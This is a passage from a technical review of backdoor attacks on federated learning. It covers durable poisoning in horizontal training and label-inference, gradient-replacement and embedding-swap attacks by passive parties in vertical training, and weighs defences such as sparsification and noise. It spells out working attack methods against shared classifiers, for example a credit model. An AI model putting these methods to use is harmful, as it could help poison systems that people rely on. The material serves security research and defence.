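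Clipping did not prevent any of this, since it limits the size of an update but not which parameters the update changes. In *BackDFL*, Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026) also tested clipping alone with 15% of clients malicious and a central server combining the updates, and found that backdoors still had the maximum durability on their scale. Random noise was more effective, cutting Neurotoxin's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41 and the baseline's from 17 to 13 in Zhang and colleagues' test. Noise changes every parameter, including those that honest clients leave alone.

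Neurotoxin is also hard to use in practice, because the attacker needs two successive versions of the shared model to find the previous round's combined update, and a client chosen at random rarely receives both. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) therefore had the attacker estimate the large coordinates from its own clean data. Neurotoxin still outlasted an ordinary attack but was slow to plant the backdoor. In a different method, which did better overall, the attacker simulated up to 11 future steps of training and optimised its update so that the backdoor would survive them.

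### Triggers fitted to the model

Later attacks also adapt the trigger to the model, so that the model needs less retraining to respond to it. *IBA* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which a second neural network adds a faint pattern to each image. The attacker trains this network until its patterns make the current model mistake images for the target class, then trains the model to respond to them. The attacker changes only parameters whose gradients on its clean data have been small, averaged over the rounds in which it took part, so it doesn't need the previous round's update.

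The durability test simulated 200 clients, including one malicious client that took part every ten rounds. On CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy was 88% when the attacker left and 83% after 250 honest rounds. On MNIST, it fell from 99.9% to 99.1%. The backdoor accuracy of Xie and colleagues' split-trigger attack fell further, from 70% to 43% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.7% to 39% on MNIST.

This test compared IBA only with the split-trigger attack. Unlike IBA, that attack used a fixed patch and wasn't designed to avoid parameters that honest clients change. The result therefore doesn't show whether the fitted trigger or the choice of parameters made IBA's backdoor last, or whether IBA outlasts Neurotoxin.

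*SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) goes further in fitting the backdoor to the model. It works on the features, the internal numbers from which the model makes its final decision, whereas ordinary poisoning teaches a model to link a trigger directly to a label. The attacker trains the model so that images with the trigger have nearly the same features as genuine images of the target class. A second term in the loss keeps the features of ordinary images close to those in the shared model. The attacker also optimises the trigger against the latest shared model, so that the trigger already pushes images towards the target class.

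The main durability test had 100 clients, ten of whom took part in each round. Three were malicious and could attack only during a window of 100 rounds. SPA's success rate then stayed above 90% for the remaining 900 rounds. Neurotoxin and most of the other attacks faded quickly. Only A3FL lasted about as long as SPA. Like SPA, it optimises its trigger, but it does so for a model trained to unlearn that trigger, and it doesn't align features.

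This suggests that the optimised trigger accounts for much of SPA's durability. Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues also supports this, although they measured success at the end of the attack window, not afterwards. On CIFAR-10, SPA succeeded on 98% of images with an optimised pixel pattern and 54% with a fixed one.

Zhu and colleagues call such a trigger a "natural backdoor" because it exploits a weakness the model already has. Honest training on ordinary images does little to remove that weakness. But the results are also harder to interpret, because an optimised trigger might work on an unpoisoned model too. Testing the same trigger on such a model would show how much of the lasting success comes from the attacker's updates.

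### More attackers, or fewer attack rounds

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, tried to make a backdoor last by giving the model many overlapping versions of the trigger. They divided it into four parts and gave each malicious client a different combination of one, two or three parts. There are 2⁴ − 2 = 14 such combinations, so the attack needs 14 malicious clients, out of 100 in the experiments. Each sent one scaled-up update. After 120 honest rounds, the success rates compared with those of the original split-trigger attack as follows:

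| Dataset | Overlapping combinations | Original split trigger |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.5% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| German traffic signs | 57.8% | 0.95% |

Lian and colleagues tried to keep the total number of altered pixels similar, but the original attack has only four malicious clients. They also tested how much the combinations contribute. On CIFAR-10, 100 rounds after the attack, 14 clients with different combinations had a success rate 9.1 points higher than 14 clients that all used the complete trigger. On Fashion-MNIST the difference was 1.9 points. Going from one attacker to 14, all with the complete trigger, added 58.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 83.4 on Fashion-MNIST. The overlapping combinations seem to help a little, but here too the number of attackers matters far more.

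The timing of an attack may matter as well. Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *STAIN-FL*, simulated four agencies that together train a model to detect crimes and accidents in surveillance video. The malicious agency, which held 38% of the training videos, relabelled incidents filmed in low light as normal. It confined its changes to between 5% and 25% of the coordinates, choosing those that honest training changes least. It attacked either continuously or only in some rounds, which the paper calls a sparse attack. (The word refers here to timing and has nothing to do with sparse gradients.)

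When the agency changed only 5% of the coordinates, backdoor accuracy took 250 rounds to settle below 25% after the sparse attack and 53 after the continuous one. Kaur and colleagues conclude that honest updates dilute a backdoor more slowly when it is injected gradually. Their other results give this only weak support. Averaged over the five shares of coordinates they tried, the drop took 120 rounds after the sparse attack and 82 after the continuous one, and for two of the five shares the backdoor from the continuous attack lasted longer. It also lasted longer on average under FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that discourages clients from moving far from the shared model, at 136 rounds compared with 119 for the sparse attack.

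The 25% threshold is also low. In every configuration, backdoor accuracy settled below 50% within 20 rounds, so neither attack would count as durable by Zhang and colleagues' usual measure. A detector without a backdoor would also miss some incidents in the dark, so part of the remaining 25% may be ordinary error. The sparse attack had a clearer advantage in stealth. Under FedAvg, it reduced main-task accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 7.5 for the continuous attack.

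STAIN-FL is the smallest of these simulations, with four clients and 1,900 videos. The tests of IBA, SPA and the overlapping triggers used 100 or 200 clients and small images. Neurotoxin simulated 8,000 Reddit users, still few compared with a network of phones. So a lifespan of several hundred rounds in these simulations doesn't predict how long a backdoor would last in a deployed system.

### Durable backdoors and top-k filters

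Neurotoxin uses parameters that sparsification tends to discard. Suppose the server keeps only the two largest entries of the combined update, and the honest part of that update is the six-entry gradient above. The server normally keeps entries 1 and 5 and discards the other four, which are the ones Neurotoxin uses.

If the attacker changes entry 1 or 5, the change reaches the model, but honest clients soon overwrite it. A change to entry 4 would last longer, but the server will apply it only if the combined value exceeds 0.7 in size, 14 times the honest value of 0.05. Clipping makes it harder to reach that size, while error feedback makes it easier by letting smaller changes accumulate. A top-k filter on the combined update therefore tends to discard changes to the coordinates where a backdoor would last longest. However, in Zhang and colleagues' Reddit test, SparseFed weakened Neurotoxin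 without stopping it.

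## How can a party without labels plant a backdoor in vertical federated learning?

In the earlier example of the bank and the online shop, the bank needs the shop's contribution for every prediction and doesn't average it with anyone else's, even if the shop is dishonest. But unlike a dishonest client in horizontal federated learning, the shop sees no labels, so it cannot mark a customer who defaulted as one who repaid. It also cannot compute the loss, because it holds only its own part of the model.

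The active party could easily plant a backdoor by using false labels to compute the gradients it returns. Liu, Yi and Chen therefore focus on attacks by a passive party, which are harder and, in their view, more likely in practice.

### Reading labels from gradients

In the simplest design, each embedding has one entry per class. The bank adds up the embeddings to get a score hⱼ for each class j, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

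Sⱼ = exp(hⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(hᵢ)

The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right class. Its gradient with respect to the scores is Sⱼ for every wrong class and Sⱼ − 1 for the right one. Suppose the bank sorts customers into three classes, and this customer defaulted:

| | Repaid on time | Repaid late | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed score | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
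| Probability | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Gradient the bank returns | 0.24 | 0.10 | −0.34 |
| Gradient if the label were "repaid on time" | −0.76 | 0.10 | 0.66 |

The gradient returned for each customer has exactly one negative entry, which belongs to the correct class because raising that score would lower the loss. The shop can therefore read every customer's label from the signs. The entries add up to zero, so the negative one is as large in magnitude as the others combined, and keeping only the largest entry of each customer's gradient would not hide the label.

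To plant the backdoor, the shop replaces the gradient for each customer whose record contains the trigger with the gradient from the last row, then updates its own network. It only has to subtract 1 from the target's entry and add 1 to the true label's entry. Over many batches, its network learns to give triggered customers a high score for "repaid on time". The bank adds this score to the one from its own features, so a high enough score from the shop outweighs the bank's.

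### Gradient replacement

The bank can prevent this by passing the embeddings through layers that it trains itself. The entries of an embedding then no longer stand for classes, and their signs don't identify the label. For this case, Liu, Yi and Chen devised a second attack, gradient replacement, which works without recovering labels. The attacker must know one training sample of the target class, for example one customer who repaid on time. Whenever that customer is in a batch, the attacker stores the gradient the bank returns for them. For every customer with the trigger, it replaces the returned gradient with the stored one, multiplied by a factor γ.

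The stored gradient shows how to change the known customer's embedding to make the target label more probable. Applying it to triggered customers pushes their embeddings in the same direction. Liu, Yi and Chen used γ = 10, and both the main task and the backdoor worked well at that value.

The trainable layer is another obstacle, because the bank still has the true labels. If triggered customers who defaulted all have similar embeddings, the layer learns that such embeddings mean default, and the backdoor fails. During training, the attacker therefore sends a random vector in place of each triggered customer's embedding, while still updating its own network with the replaced gradients. This keeps the bank from seeing the poisoned embeddings with their true labels. The attacker sends them only once the model is in use, when the bank's layer is likely to treat them like other embeddings from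 the target class.

One experiment used NUS-WIDE, the set of web images with accompanying text. The attacker held the text features, and another passive party held the image features. The attacker wanted the model to classify examples with the trigger as buildings. Of the 152 training examples with the trigger, 125 showed animals and only three showed buildings. In the other experiment, each passive party held half of the image of each handwritten digit, and the attacker marked four pixels in 1% of the images.

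When the active party only added up the embeddings, both backdoors worked and main-task accuracy stayed high. With a trainable layer of 32 nodes, the backdoor failed on the digits despite the random vectors, but it still worked on NUS-WIDE. The layer also raised main-task accuracy on the digits from 95.7% to 97.1%, so an active party has little reason to leave it out. Adding noise to the returned gradients weakened the NUS-WIDE backdoor but reduced main-task accuracy, and sparsification gave better results.

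### Encrypted gradients

*Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2021) considers systems that encrypt these messages. Homomorphic encryption lets a party do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without being able to read them. The shop computes the gradient for its own parameters in encrypted form, and a trusted third party decrypts only the average over the batch, so the shop never sees the gradient for a single customer.

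The average can still reveal the labels. For the last layer of the shop's network, it has the form

Q = UA

where U holds the unknown gradients of the individual customers, one column each, and A holds the numbers that the shop itself fed into that layer, one row per customer. The shop knows Q and A. If the rows of A are linearly independent, it can solve for U and read the labels from the signs. This requires a batch no larger than the number of inputs to the layer, for example 32 customers for 32 inputs.

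For larger batches, the attacker guesses the labels and the other party's scores, and adjusts the guesses until they reproduce the observed average. On CIFAR-10, this recovered 97.7% of labels with batches of 128 and 89.3% with batches of 2,048, without any labelled samples. However, the method assumes that the active party only adds up the scores and applies softmax.

The attacker can also alter encrypted gradients it cannot read. In the table above, it would add an encrypted 1 to the entry for "defaulted" and subtract an encrypted 1 from the entry for "repaid on time". To do this, it must know the customer's label from an earlier training run. Gradient replacement removes that requirement. The attacker replaces a poisoned sample's encrypted gradient with a copy of a known target sample's, multiplied by γ. One known target sample is enough in principle, though the experiments used ten. The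 backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time in some settings.

### Teaching the active party the trigger

With gradient replacement, only the attacker's own network learns to respond to the trigger. Three attacks from 2023 also train the active party's layers to respond to it. They use clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker leaves the labels unchanged and tampers with samples that already have the target label. The attacker must first find such samples.

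Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *VILLAIN*, start from one known sample of the target class and test others by swapping embeddings. Suppose the shop knows that customer T repaid on time and wants to know whether customer i did. It first sends i's own embedding and notes the length of the returned gradient. The next time i appears in a batch, it sends T's embedding instead. If i also repaid on time, the swap hardly affects the loss and the gradient stays short. If i defaulted, T's embedding misleads the bank's model, the loss rises and the gradient gets longer. The attacker assigns i to the target class if

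‖ĝᵢ‖ / ‖gᵢ‖ ≤ θ and ‖gᵢ‖ ≤ μ

where gᵢ is the gradient for i's own embedding, ĝᵢ is the gradient after the swap, and θ and μ are thresholds. Testing every sample would disturb the training, so a small classifier picks the likeliest candidates, 14 in each batch of 128 for CIFAR-10. On that dataset, 96% of the samples that the attacker assigned to the target class belonged to it.

In VILLAIN, the attacker adds the trigger directly to the embedding. The trigger is a pattern of two small increases followed by two small decreases, repeated over the entries that vary most between samples, where a change is harder to notice. During training, the attacker randomly varies the trigger's strength and leaves out some of its entries, which makes the backdoor more robust. Before the poisoning starts, the attacker trains its own network at a higher learning rate to increase its influence on the active party's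 predictions.

With two participants and 1% of samples poisoned, VILLAIN succeeded on 98.7% of CIFAR-10 images. The rate was 98.6% with four participants, 65.6% with eight and 23.6% with sixteen. Additional participants therefore dilute the attack in vertical federated learning too, since an attacker that supplies a sixteenth of the numbers has less influence on the prediction than one that supplies half.

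The other two attacks are both called BadVFL. *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (Xuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also starts from one sample whose label the attacker knows, but it compares the directions of gradients, whereas VILLAIN compares their lengths. In each batch, the attacker replaces its features for five random samples with those of the known sample. If a returned gradient points in a similar direction to the known sample's (a cosine similarity above 0.6, where 1 means identical directions), the attacker assumes the two samples have the same label.

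The trigger for images is a small white square. Adding it to the samples found in this way gave an attack success rate of only 46% on CIFAR-10, because the model could already recognise the class from ordinary features and so could fit the training data with little reliance on the trigger. Xuan and colleagues therefore had the attacker replace its half of each image with its half of a randomly chosen one before adding the square. The square was then the only reliable sign of the target class in the attacker's half, and the success rate rose to 95%.

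In the same tests, gradient replacement reached 44% and lowered main-task accuracy from 81% to 77%. Its success depended heavily on which target sample the attacker knew. Xuan and colleagues' own attack did worse on photographs when the active party had more layers, because the gradients then indicated the labels less reliably.

*BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) gives the attacker more labelled data, 40 images for CIFAR-10. The attacker trains a classifier on the embeddings of these images and uses it to guess the other labels. It then chooses a source class and a target class, and replaces some target-class images with altered ones whose embeddings resemble those of triggered source-class images. The active party still holds the target-class label for the replaced images, so its model learns to give triggered source-class images that label as well. The trigger is a 5×5-pixel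 patch. Placing it where the classifier is most sensitive to changes gave a success rate of 85%, compared with 62% for a random position.

The attacker also has to decide when to stop inferring labels and start poisoning. In a training run of 100 rounds, switching after round 10 gave a success rate of 35%, because the guessed labels were still inaccurate. Switching after round 90 gave 37%, because the model had too little time left to learn the trigger. Switching at round 60 worked best, at 85%.

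For these results, the attacker altered 10% of the target-class images. That is about 1% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set, similar to the share poisoned in the other two attacks. When the attacker altered 1% of the target-class images, the success rate was 61%. Main-task accuracy fell by four percentage points when the attacker altered 10%, a larger drop than with VILLAIN or the attack by Xuan and colleagues.

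### Swapping embeddings at prediction time

A passive party may not have to tamper with training at all. In horizontal federated learning, an attacker needs a trigger because others will run the finished model without it, but a passive party can send a false embedding whenever the active party asks for one. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Trigger Essential?*, build an attack on this difference. The attacker

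1. takes part honestly in training and records the embeddings its network produces;
2. sorts them into clusters and uses one labelled sample per class to work out which cluster belongs to which class;
3. takes the centre of the target class's cluster, multiplies it by an amplification factor and adds a little random noise, so that the false embeddings are not all identical;
4. sends one of these in place of the real embedding when it wants the model to give the target answer.

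The amplification offsets the influence of the other passive parties. Liu, Lou and colleagues recommend a factor slightly above the ratio of honest to dishonest passive parties, such as a little over 3 when three are honest and one is not. Above twice that ratio, the success rate usually fell sharply.

With four passive parties on CIFAR-10, the new attack succeeded 85% of the time, though results varied by about 11 points between runs. Three other attacks (VILLAIN, BASL, and BadVFL by Naseri and colleagues) all stayed below 10%. On Criteo, a set of advertising records with only two classes, all four attacks succeeded almost every time. The new attack weakened with more passive parties, and its success rate on CINIC-10, a larger set of similar photographs, fell from 100% with one passive party to 54% with 32.

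The comparison with VILLAIN is doubtful, because Bai and colleagues had reported 98.6% with four participants on the same dataset. Label inference may explain the difference. In their tests, 91% of the samples that the attacker assigned to the target class belonged to it, while all four attacks in the new comparison inferred labels with about 21% accuracy. The two measures may not be the same, but the similarity of the four attacks' accuracies suggests that they all used the same weak inference method and that VILLAIN ran without its embedding swaps. Poor labels affect the new attack less, because it needs one good embedding for the target class and doesn't have to label individual samples correctly.

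This attack is not a backdoor by the usual definition, because the attacker doesn't train any hidden behaviour into the model. The result for the bank is much the same, since the shop can still choose which customers look creditworthy. But a defence that looks for signs of poisoning during training can't detect the attack, because no poisoning takes place then.

### The same attacks under common conditions

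The original studies used different networks and training settings, and nearly all cut ordinary images into pieces to imitate parties with different features. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents BVBench, a benchmark that runs nine attacks under common conditions. Every model trains for 50 epochs (passes through the data) with the Adam optimiser and the same learning rate, and the active party always has two trainable layers.

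Besides CIFAR-10, BVBench has five datasets whose features divide naturally between parties. They include satellite images split among 16 parties, movement data (KU-HAR), heart recordings (PTB-XL) and a two-class version of NUS-WIDE with five parties. The table gives attack success rates for the three attacks from 2023 and for two others, LMP and BackSplitVFL, which need several labelled samples of the target class.

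| Dataset | Expected without a backdoor | VILLAIN | BadVFL, Naseri and colleagues | BadVFL, Xuan and colleagues | LMP | BackSplitVFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 10% | 15% | 57% | 92% | 88% |
| Satellite | 25% | 15% | 8% | 26% | 69% | 100% |
| KU-HAR | 6% | 0% | 5% | 7% | 36% | 72% |
| PTB-XL | 20% | 26% | 20% | 74% | 58% | 99% |
| Vehicle | 33% | 41% | 37% | 93% | 96% | 88% |
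| NUS-WIDE | 50% | 55% | 50% | 99% | 100% | 82% |

The second column is needed because Zhao and colleagues count inputs that already belong to the target class. VILLAIN's 10% on CIFAR-10 and the 50% for Naseri and colleagues' attack on NUS-WIDE therefore mean that the backdoors had no measurable effect. On KU-HAR, VILLAIN also reduced the main-task score, an average over classes that gives rare ones equal weight, from 63% to 12%.

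It isn't clear why VILLAIN does so much worse here than in the original tests. Bai and colleagues found that changing either side's network made little difference, so the cause may be the optimiser, the learning rate, the length of the embeddings or details of the implementation. An attacker cannot choose the active party's settings, so an attack that works only with some of them is a smaller threat. But the attacker can adjust its own settings, and Zhao and colleagues mostly kept the published ones, reusing those for CIFAR-10 on the other datasets. The low figures therefore show that these attacks don't transfer well as published, but a determined attacker might make them work better.

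Zhao and colleagues conclude that attacks are considerably less effective than earlier work implied. The results for VILLAIN and for Naseri and colleagues' BadVFL fit this conclusion, since both attacks hardly worked on any of the six datasets. The other attacks in the table fit it less well. LMP exceeded 90% on three datasets, and BackSplitVFL reached at least 72% on all six. Both add their triggers to the embedding. On the satellite images, attacks that did this were more effective than attacks that altered the input, whether the attacker was one of two parties or one of sixteen. A trigger in the input has to pass through the attacker's own network first, which may weaken it.

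Success rates can differ widely between target classes, so an average can be misleading. On the satellite images, almost every attack worked best when the target was the most common class. When BackSplitVFL was used to plant a backdoor for every class at once, it succeeded on 100% of inputs for the most common class and failed for all the others. Some attacks were also unstable. On the Vehicle data, the success rate of an attack called BAEVFL dropped from 100% to 0% from one epoch to the next and was back at 100% two epochs later, so reporting only the final epoch could give either result.

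The effective attacks were easy to detect. Zhao and colleagues compared the largest entry of each embedding with the values typical in training. For attacks with high success rates, this test separated poisoned embeddings from honest ones almost perfectly, even when the active party didn't know the true labels. For attacks that succeeded less than 20% of the time, the test was only a little better than guessing. BackSplitVFL already limits its poisoned embeddings to the largest values found in honest ones, but values near that limit are rare enough to stand out. A tighter limit might hide the attack better but could also weaken the backdoor, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether an attack can be both effective and hard to detect. Even a bank that detected the attack would have trouble removing the shop, since the model cannot make predictions without the shop's embeddings.

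### Is it realistic for the attacker to know a label?

Zhao and colleagues also object to the attacks' assumptions. They argue that a passive party in a real system would not know what the classes mean, how many there are, or the label of any sample, because the active party doesn't have to disclose this. If the attacker knows nothing about the task, they write, "no existing attacks remain feasible". This follows for the nine attacks they examined, because each requires labelled samples or access to the active party's predictions. The attack by Liu, Lou and colleagues, which they did not test, would also fail because it requires a labelled sample for each class.

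The claim is too broad for systems in which the active party only adds up class scores. In those systems, the length of the embedding equals the number of classes, and the shop can use the signs of the gradients to sort customers into classes without any labelled sample. It would still have to find out which class means "repaid on time". Zhao and colleagues themselves suggest that an attacker could plant a separate trigger for each class, use the triggers once the model is running, and observe the decisions. For instance, an employee of the shop could apply for a loan. BVBench's models have trainable layers and don't leak labels in this simple way, so the attacker's prior knowledge matters more for those models.

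VILLAIN and the attack by Xuan and colleagues require only one labelled sample, which seems obtainable. Liu, Lou and colleagues argue that the parties work towards a common training objective and usually share a few examples beforehand, but they give no evidence that this is usual. Zhao and colleagues also give no evidence that passive parties are kept in ignorance. But they say that the parties negotiate payment and the design of the model before training starts, and a shop could hardly set a price without some idea of what the bank wants. Some of the shop's employees probably also have loans from the bank, and any of them could supply the label by saying whether they repaid on time.

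Having one correct label doesn't guarantee that the attacker can infer the rest. Zhao and colleagues tested LFBA, an attack that infers its own labels, by giving it labels of controlled quality. On the Vehicle data, making the labels 20% worse could cut the success rate by more than 25%. On the satellite images, the attack failed even with perfect labels.

The objection is stronger when the attacker needs a labelled sample from each of many classes, or when the people in the data never learn their own labels. For example, a customer knows about a missed repayment, but not whether the bank has marked the account as suspicious.

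## Does sparsifying the returned gradients stop backdoors in vertical federated learning?

Most of these attacks depend on the gradients that the active party returns. In the running example, the bank could therefore try to defend itself by sending the shop only the largest entries of each gradient. In the first experiment with this defence, in 2020, it weakened a backdoor without reducing accuracy. Later tests used other attacks and often heavier compression. In most of them, the defence gave little protection, greatly reduced accuracy, or did both.

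### The 2020 experiment

Liu, Yi and Chen tested their defences against gradient replacement, in which a passive party applies one recorded gradient to every triggered sample. The two passive parties, one of them malicious, each ran a small network that produced embeddings of 32 numbers. They trained on batches of 64 samples.

A trainable layer at the active party had already stopped the backdoor on the MNIST digits, so the remaining tests focused on NUS-WIDE. Random noise with a variance above 0.05 clearly weakened the backdoor but also made the model less accurate on ordinary examples. Clipping the gradients worked less well than adding noise.

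The active party sparsified the gradients using the method Lin and colleagues designed to save bandwidth, including error feedback. Liu, Yi and Chen tried several drop rates, with and without the trainable layer. They report that sparsification weakened the backdoor without hurting main-task accuracy, and they recommend combining it with a trainable layer.

The evidence for this is thin. The results appear only as curves, and the text doesn't give the drop in backdoor accuracy. The attacker had 152 triggered examples for training, and the test set contained only 102. If a backdoor worked half the time, its measured success rate on 102 examples would usually fall between 40% and 60%. Liu, Yi and Chen repeated the noise test 20 times to even out such chance effects but don't mention doing so for sparsification. The attacker also didn't adapt to the defence and still multiplied the recorded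 gradient by 10.

### Why might the backdoor suffer more than the main task?

Liu, Yi and Chen don't explain why sparsification would hurt the backdoor but not the main task. One possible reason is that the attacker reuses a single gradient. Suppose the shop knows that customer T repaid on time, and the bank's complete gradient for T is (0.30, −0.05, 0.20, −0.25, 0.10, 0.02). If the bank keeps only two entries, the shop records (0.30, 0, 0, −0.25, 0, 0). It then applies this incomplete gradient to every triggered customer until T next appears in a batch.

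Sparsification may harm honest training less than it harms the backdoor. An ordinary update sums gradients from many customers, and their large entries differ, so an entry dropped for one customer is often kept for another. Error feedback also sends the dropped values later.

This is only a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. The two entries that the bank keeps make up 74% of the squared length of T's gradient, so the incomplete gradient points in much the same direction as the complete one (their cosine similarity is 0.86). Since the attacker multiplies the incomplete gradient by 10, a roughly correct direction may be enough.

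It is also unclear how much error feedback helps here. In ordinary training, each gradient entry belongs to the same parameter in every round, so a stored value is always added back to the right one. But the gradient the bank returns has a row for each customer in the batch, and the next batch contains different customers. If the bank stores the dropped values by customer, it can't use them until that customer comes up again, usually a full pass through the data later. The stored values would then also fill in the missing entries of T's gradient, which helps the attacker. If the bank stores them by position in the batch, it adds them to the wrong customers' rows. Liu, Yi and Chen don't specify which method they used.

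An experiment could settle this by running the defence with and without the store, or by giving the attacker T's complete gradient while the bank sparsifies all the others. The later tests described below do neither.

### Dropping 99% of the gradient

A year later, Liu, Zou and colleagues tested sparsification against gradient replacement in a system with encrypted messages, and got nearly the opposite result. They used MNIST, NUS-WIDE and 20 classes of CIFAR-100, with drop rates from 99.0% to 99.9%. Sparsification left backdoor accuracy high and main-task accuracy low. They also ran a second CIFAR-100 test in which three passive parties attacked together, each with one pixel of the trigger. In both CIFAR-100 tests, raising the drop rate weakened the backdoor, but main-task accuracy also fell sharply.

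The extreme drop rates probably explain much of the disagreement. Lin and colleagues could drop 99.9% of a gradient because it had an entry for each of a model's millions of parameters, and most of those entries were redundant. A returned gradient is far smaller. With ten classes and an active party that only adds up scores, it has ten entries per sample, so a drop rate of 99% leaves an average of one entry for every ten samples. The passive party then learns nothing from most samples in that step. Liu, Zou and colleagues were also proposing a rival defence, which disguises the labels, and they didn't report backdoor results for sparsification at lower drop rates.

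They also tried a milder setting against attacks that only infer labels. On CIFAR-10, compression at a rate of 0.1 cut the accuracy of an attack that reads labels directly from the gradients from 100% to 0.6%, but the model's own accuracy fell from 83% to 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Against their own attack, which reconstructs labels from averaged gradients, compression barely reduced the share of labels recovered, from 89% to 87%, while the model's accuracy dropped from 82% to 18%.

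### An attack that survives compression

*HASSLE* (2025) describes an attack on systems whose active party has trainable layers. The attacker

1. trains its own network on its unlabelled data before the joint training starts, so that the active party's model will come to rely heavily on its embeddings;
2. finds samples of the target class by comparing the directions of their returned gradients with that of one known sample, averaged over several passes through the data;
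3. sends one artificial embedding in place of the real embeddings of those samples, and uses the returned gradients to improve it;
4. sends this embedding whenever it wants the target answer from the finished model.

The paper tests the attack at compression rates of 0.1 and 0.2. These appear to be the shares of entries the active party keeps, since the model is more accurate at 0.2, so the drop rates would be 90% and 80%. The table gives the attack success rate followed by the main-task score, both in per cent. ImageNette contains larger photographs in ten classes, and Income contains census records.

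| Dataset | No defence | 80% dropped | 90% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.8 / 83.2 | 100 / 81.6 | 100 / 73.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.0 / 51.5 | 47.7 / 49.3 | 20.7 / 45.8 |
| ImageNette | 99.3 / 78.9 | 100 / 76.9 | 100 / 69.7 |
| NUS-WIDE | about 100 / 66.4 | 100 / 56.3 | 100 / 49.6 |
| Income | 100 / 65.4 | 100 / 65.2 | 100 / 65.4 |

On four of the five datasets, compression had no effect on the attack. On NUS-WIDE, the dataset used for the promising 2020 result, it lowered the model's accuracy by up to 17 points and left the attack fully effective. The two experiments used different attacks, feature splits and networks. *HASSLE* also doesn't mention storing the dropped entries, and not doing so could explain why accuracy on the main task fell here but not in 2020.

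The exception is CIFAR-100, where the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 21% while the model's accuracy fell by about six points. The paper's explanation is that the attacker couldn't improve its artificial embedding with only part of the gradient. Like the similar hypothesis about incomplete recorded gradients, this is untested, and it doesn't explain why the attack did so well on the other datasets. Those may have been easier to attack, since CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes and the attacker could poison only 0.25% of its training samples, compared with at least 2.5% on the others.

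Noise worked better than compression against this attack. In a separate test, the active party clipped the returned gradients and added random noise. At the highest noise level, the attack's success rate fell to 48% on CIFAR-10 and 29% on NUS-WIDE, with main-task scores of 80% and 66%. Noise didn't help at all on Income. Liu, Yi and Chen had found the opposite ranking of noise and compression on NUS-WIDE.

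The difference probably comes from label inference. The attack finds target-class samples by the direction of their gradients, and keeping just the largest entries changes that direction only moderately. Under the heavier compression, at least 93% of the samples the attacker picked belonged to the target class on every dataset. Noise changes every entry independently and can turn the gradient much further. At the highest noise level, only 40% of the attacker's picks were correct on CIFAR-10 and 47% on NUS-WIDE.

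Other work also suggests that compression hides labels poorly. *LEA* (2026) presents a different label-inference attack and reports that compression affected it relatively little because the remaining entries still carried important information. This is consistent with the simplest systems, in which the largest entry of each customer's gradient is enough to reveal the label.

### Attacks that need little from the returned gradients

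Liu, Lou and colleagues tested compression against their own triggerless attack, in which the passive party trains honestly and swaps in a false embedding at prediction time, and against three older attacks: VILLAIN, BASL, and the BadVFL attack by Naseri and colleagues. They ran these tests with only two parties because the older attacks had performed badly with more than two.

Compression worked best against VILLAIN and BASL, but only at high compression rates. Liu, Lou and colleagues describe its effect on the model's accuracy as marginal, and show the attacks' success rates only in a graph. The result for VILLAIN is more meaningful because, without a defence, that attack succeeded at least 98% of the time on all five of their datasets. BASL without a defence succeeded on only 16% of CIFAR-10 images and 10% of CINIC-10 images. Both datasets have ten classes, so these rates are close to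 what a model without a backdoor would produce, and compression could reduce them very little.

It isn't obvious why compression should stop VILLAIN, because the trigger is in the embedding, which the defence leaves unchanged. Compression might worsen the attacker's guesses about labels, or it might slow the training of the attacker's network and so reduce that network's influence on the bank's predictions. Both explanations would fit compression's failure to stop the attack in *HASSLE*, which still identified the right samples and had trained its network beforehand. Liu, Lou and colleagues don't test either explanation.

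Sparsification gave little protection against the triggerless attack. The attacker needs its own network to produce embeddings that separate the classes well, and the bank needs those embeddings for accurate predictions, so sparsification mild enough to keep the model accurate also leaves the attacker with a good network. This limit doesn't depend on the drop rate or on how the bank stores the dropped entries. Only a defence that examines or restricts the embeddings themselves can avoid it.

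### Pruning in BVBench

Zhao and colleagues ran the broadest test, with nine attacks against eight defences on the five BVBench datasets whose features divide naturally between parties. They call sparsification "gradient pruning". The table compares it with gradient noise and with GBD, a vertical federated learning defence that looks for poisoned embeddings at prediction time. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the main-task score, averaged over all nine attacks. The second column gives the expected success rate for a model that ignores the trigger.

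| Dataset | Expected without a backdoor | No defence | Pruning | Noise | GBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 25 | 37.3 / 63.7 | 34.6 / 60.3 | 33.6 / 41.0 | 21.2 / 60.9 |
| KU-HAR | 6 | 20.5 / 62.8 | 20.1 / 58.9 | 15.7 / 40.9 | 15.2 / 60.0 |
| PTB-XL | 20 | 49.5 / 41.9 | 39.3 / 35.6 | 24.4 / 14.2 | 30.1 / 40.5 |
| Vehicle | 33 | 73.7 / 83.7 | 67.3 / 84.7 | 57.2 / 82.7 | 37.6 / 81.1 |
| NUS-WIDE | 50 | 82.8 / 78.1 | 79.1 / 78.7 | 54.4 / 75.9 | 71.8 / 74.0 |
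| Mean | 27 | 52.8 / 66.0 | 48.1 / 63.6 | 37.1 / 51.0 | 35.2 / 63.3 |

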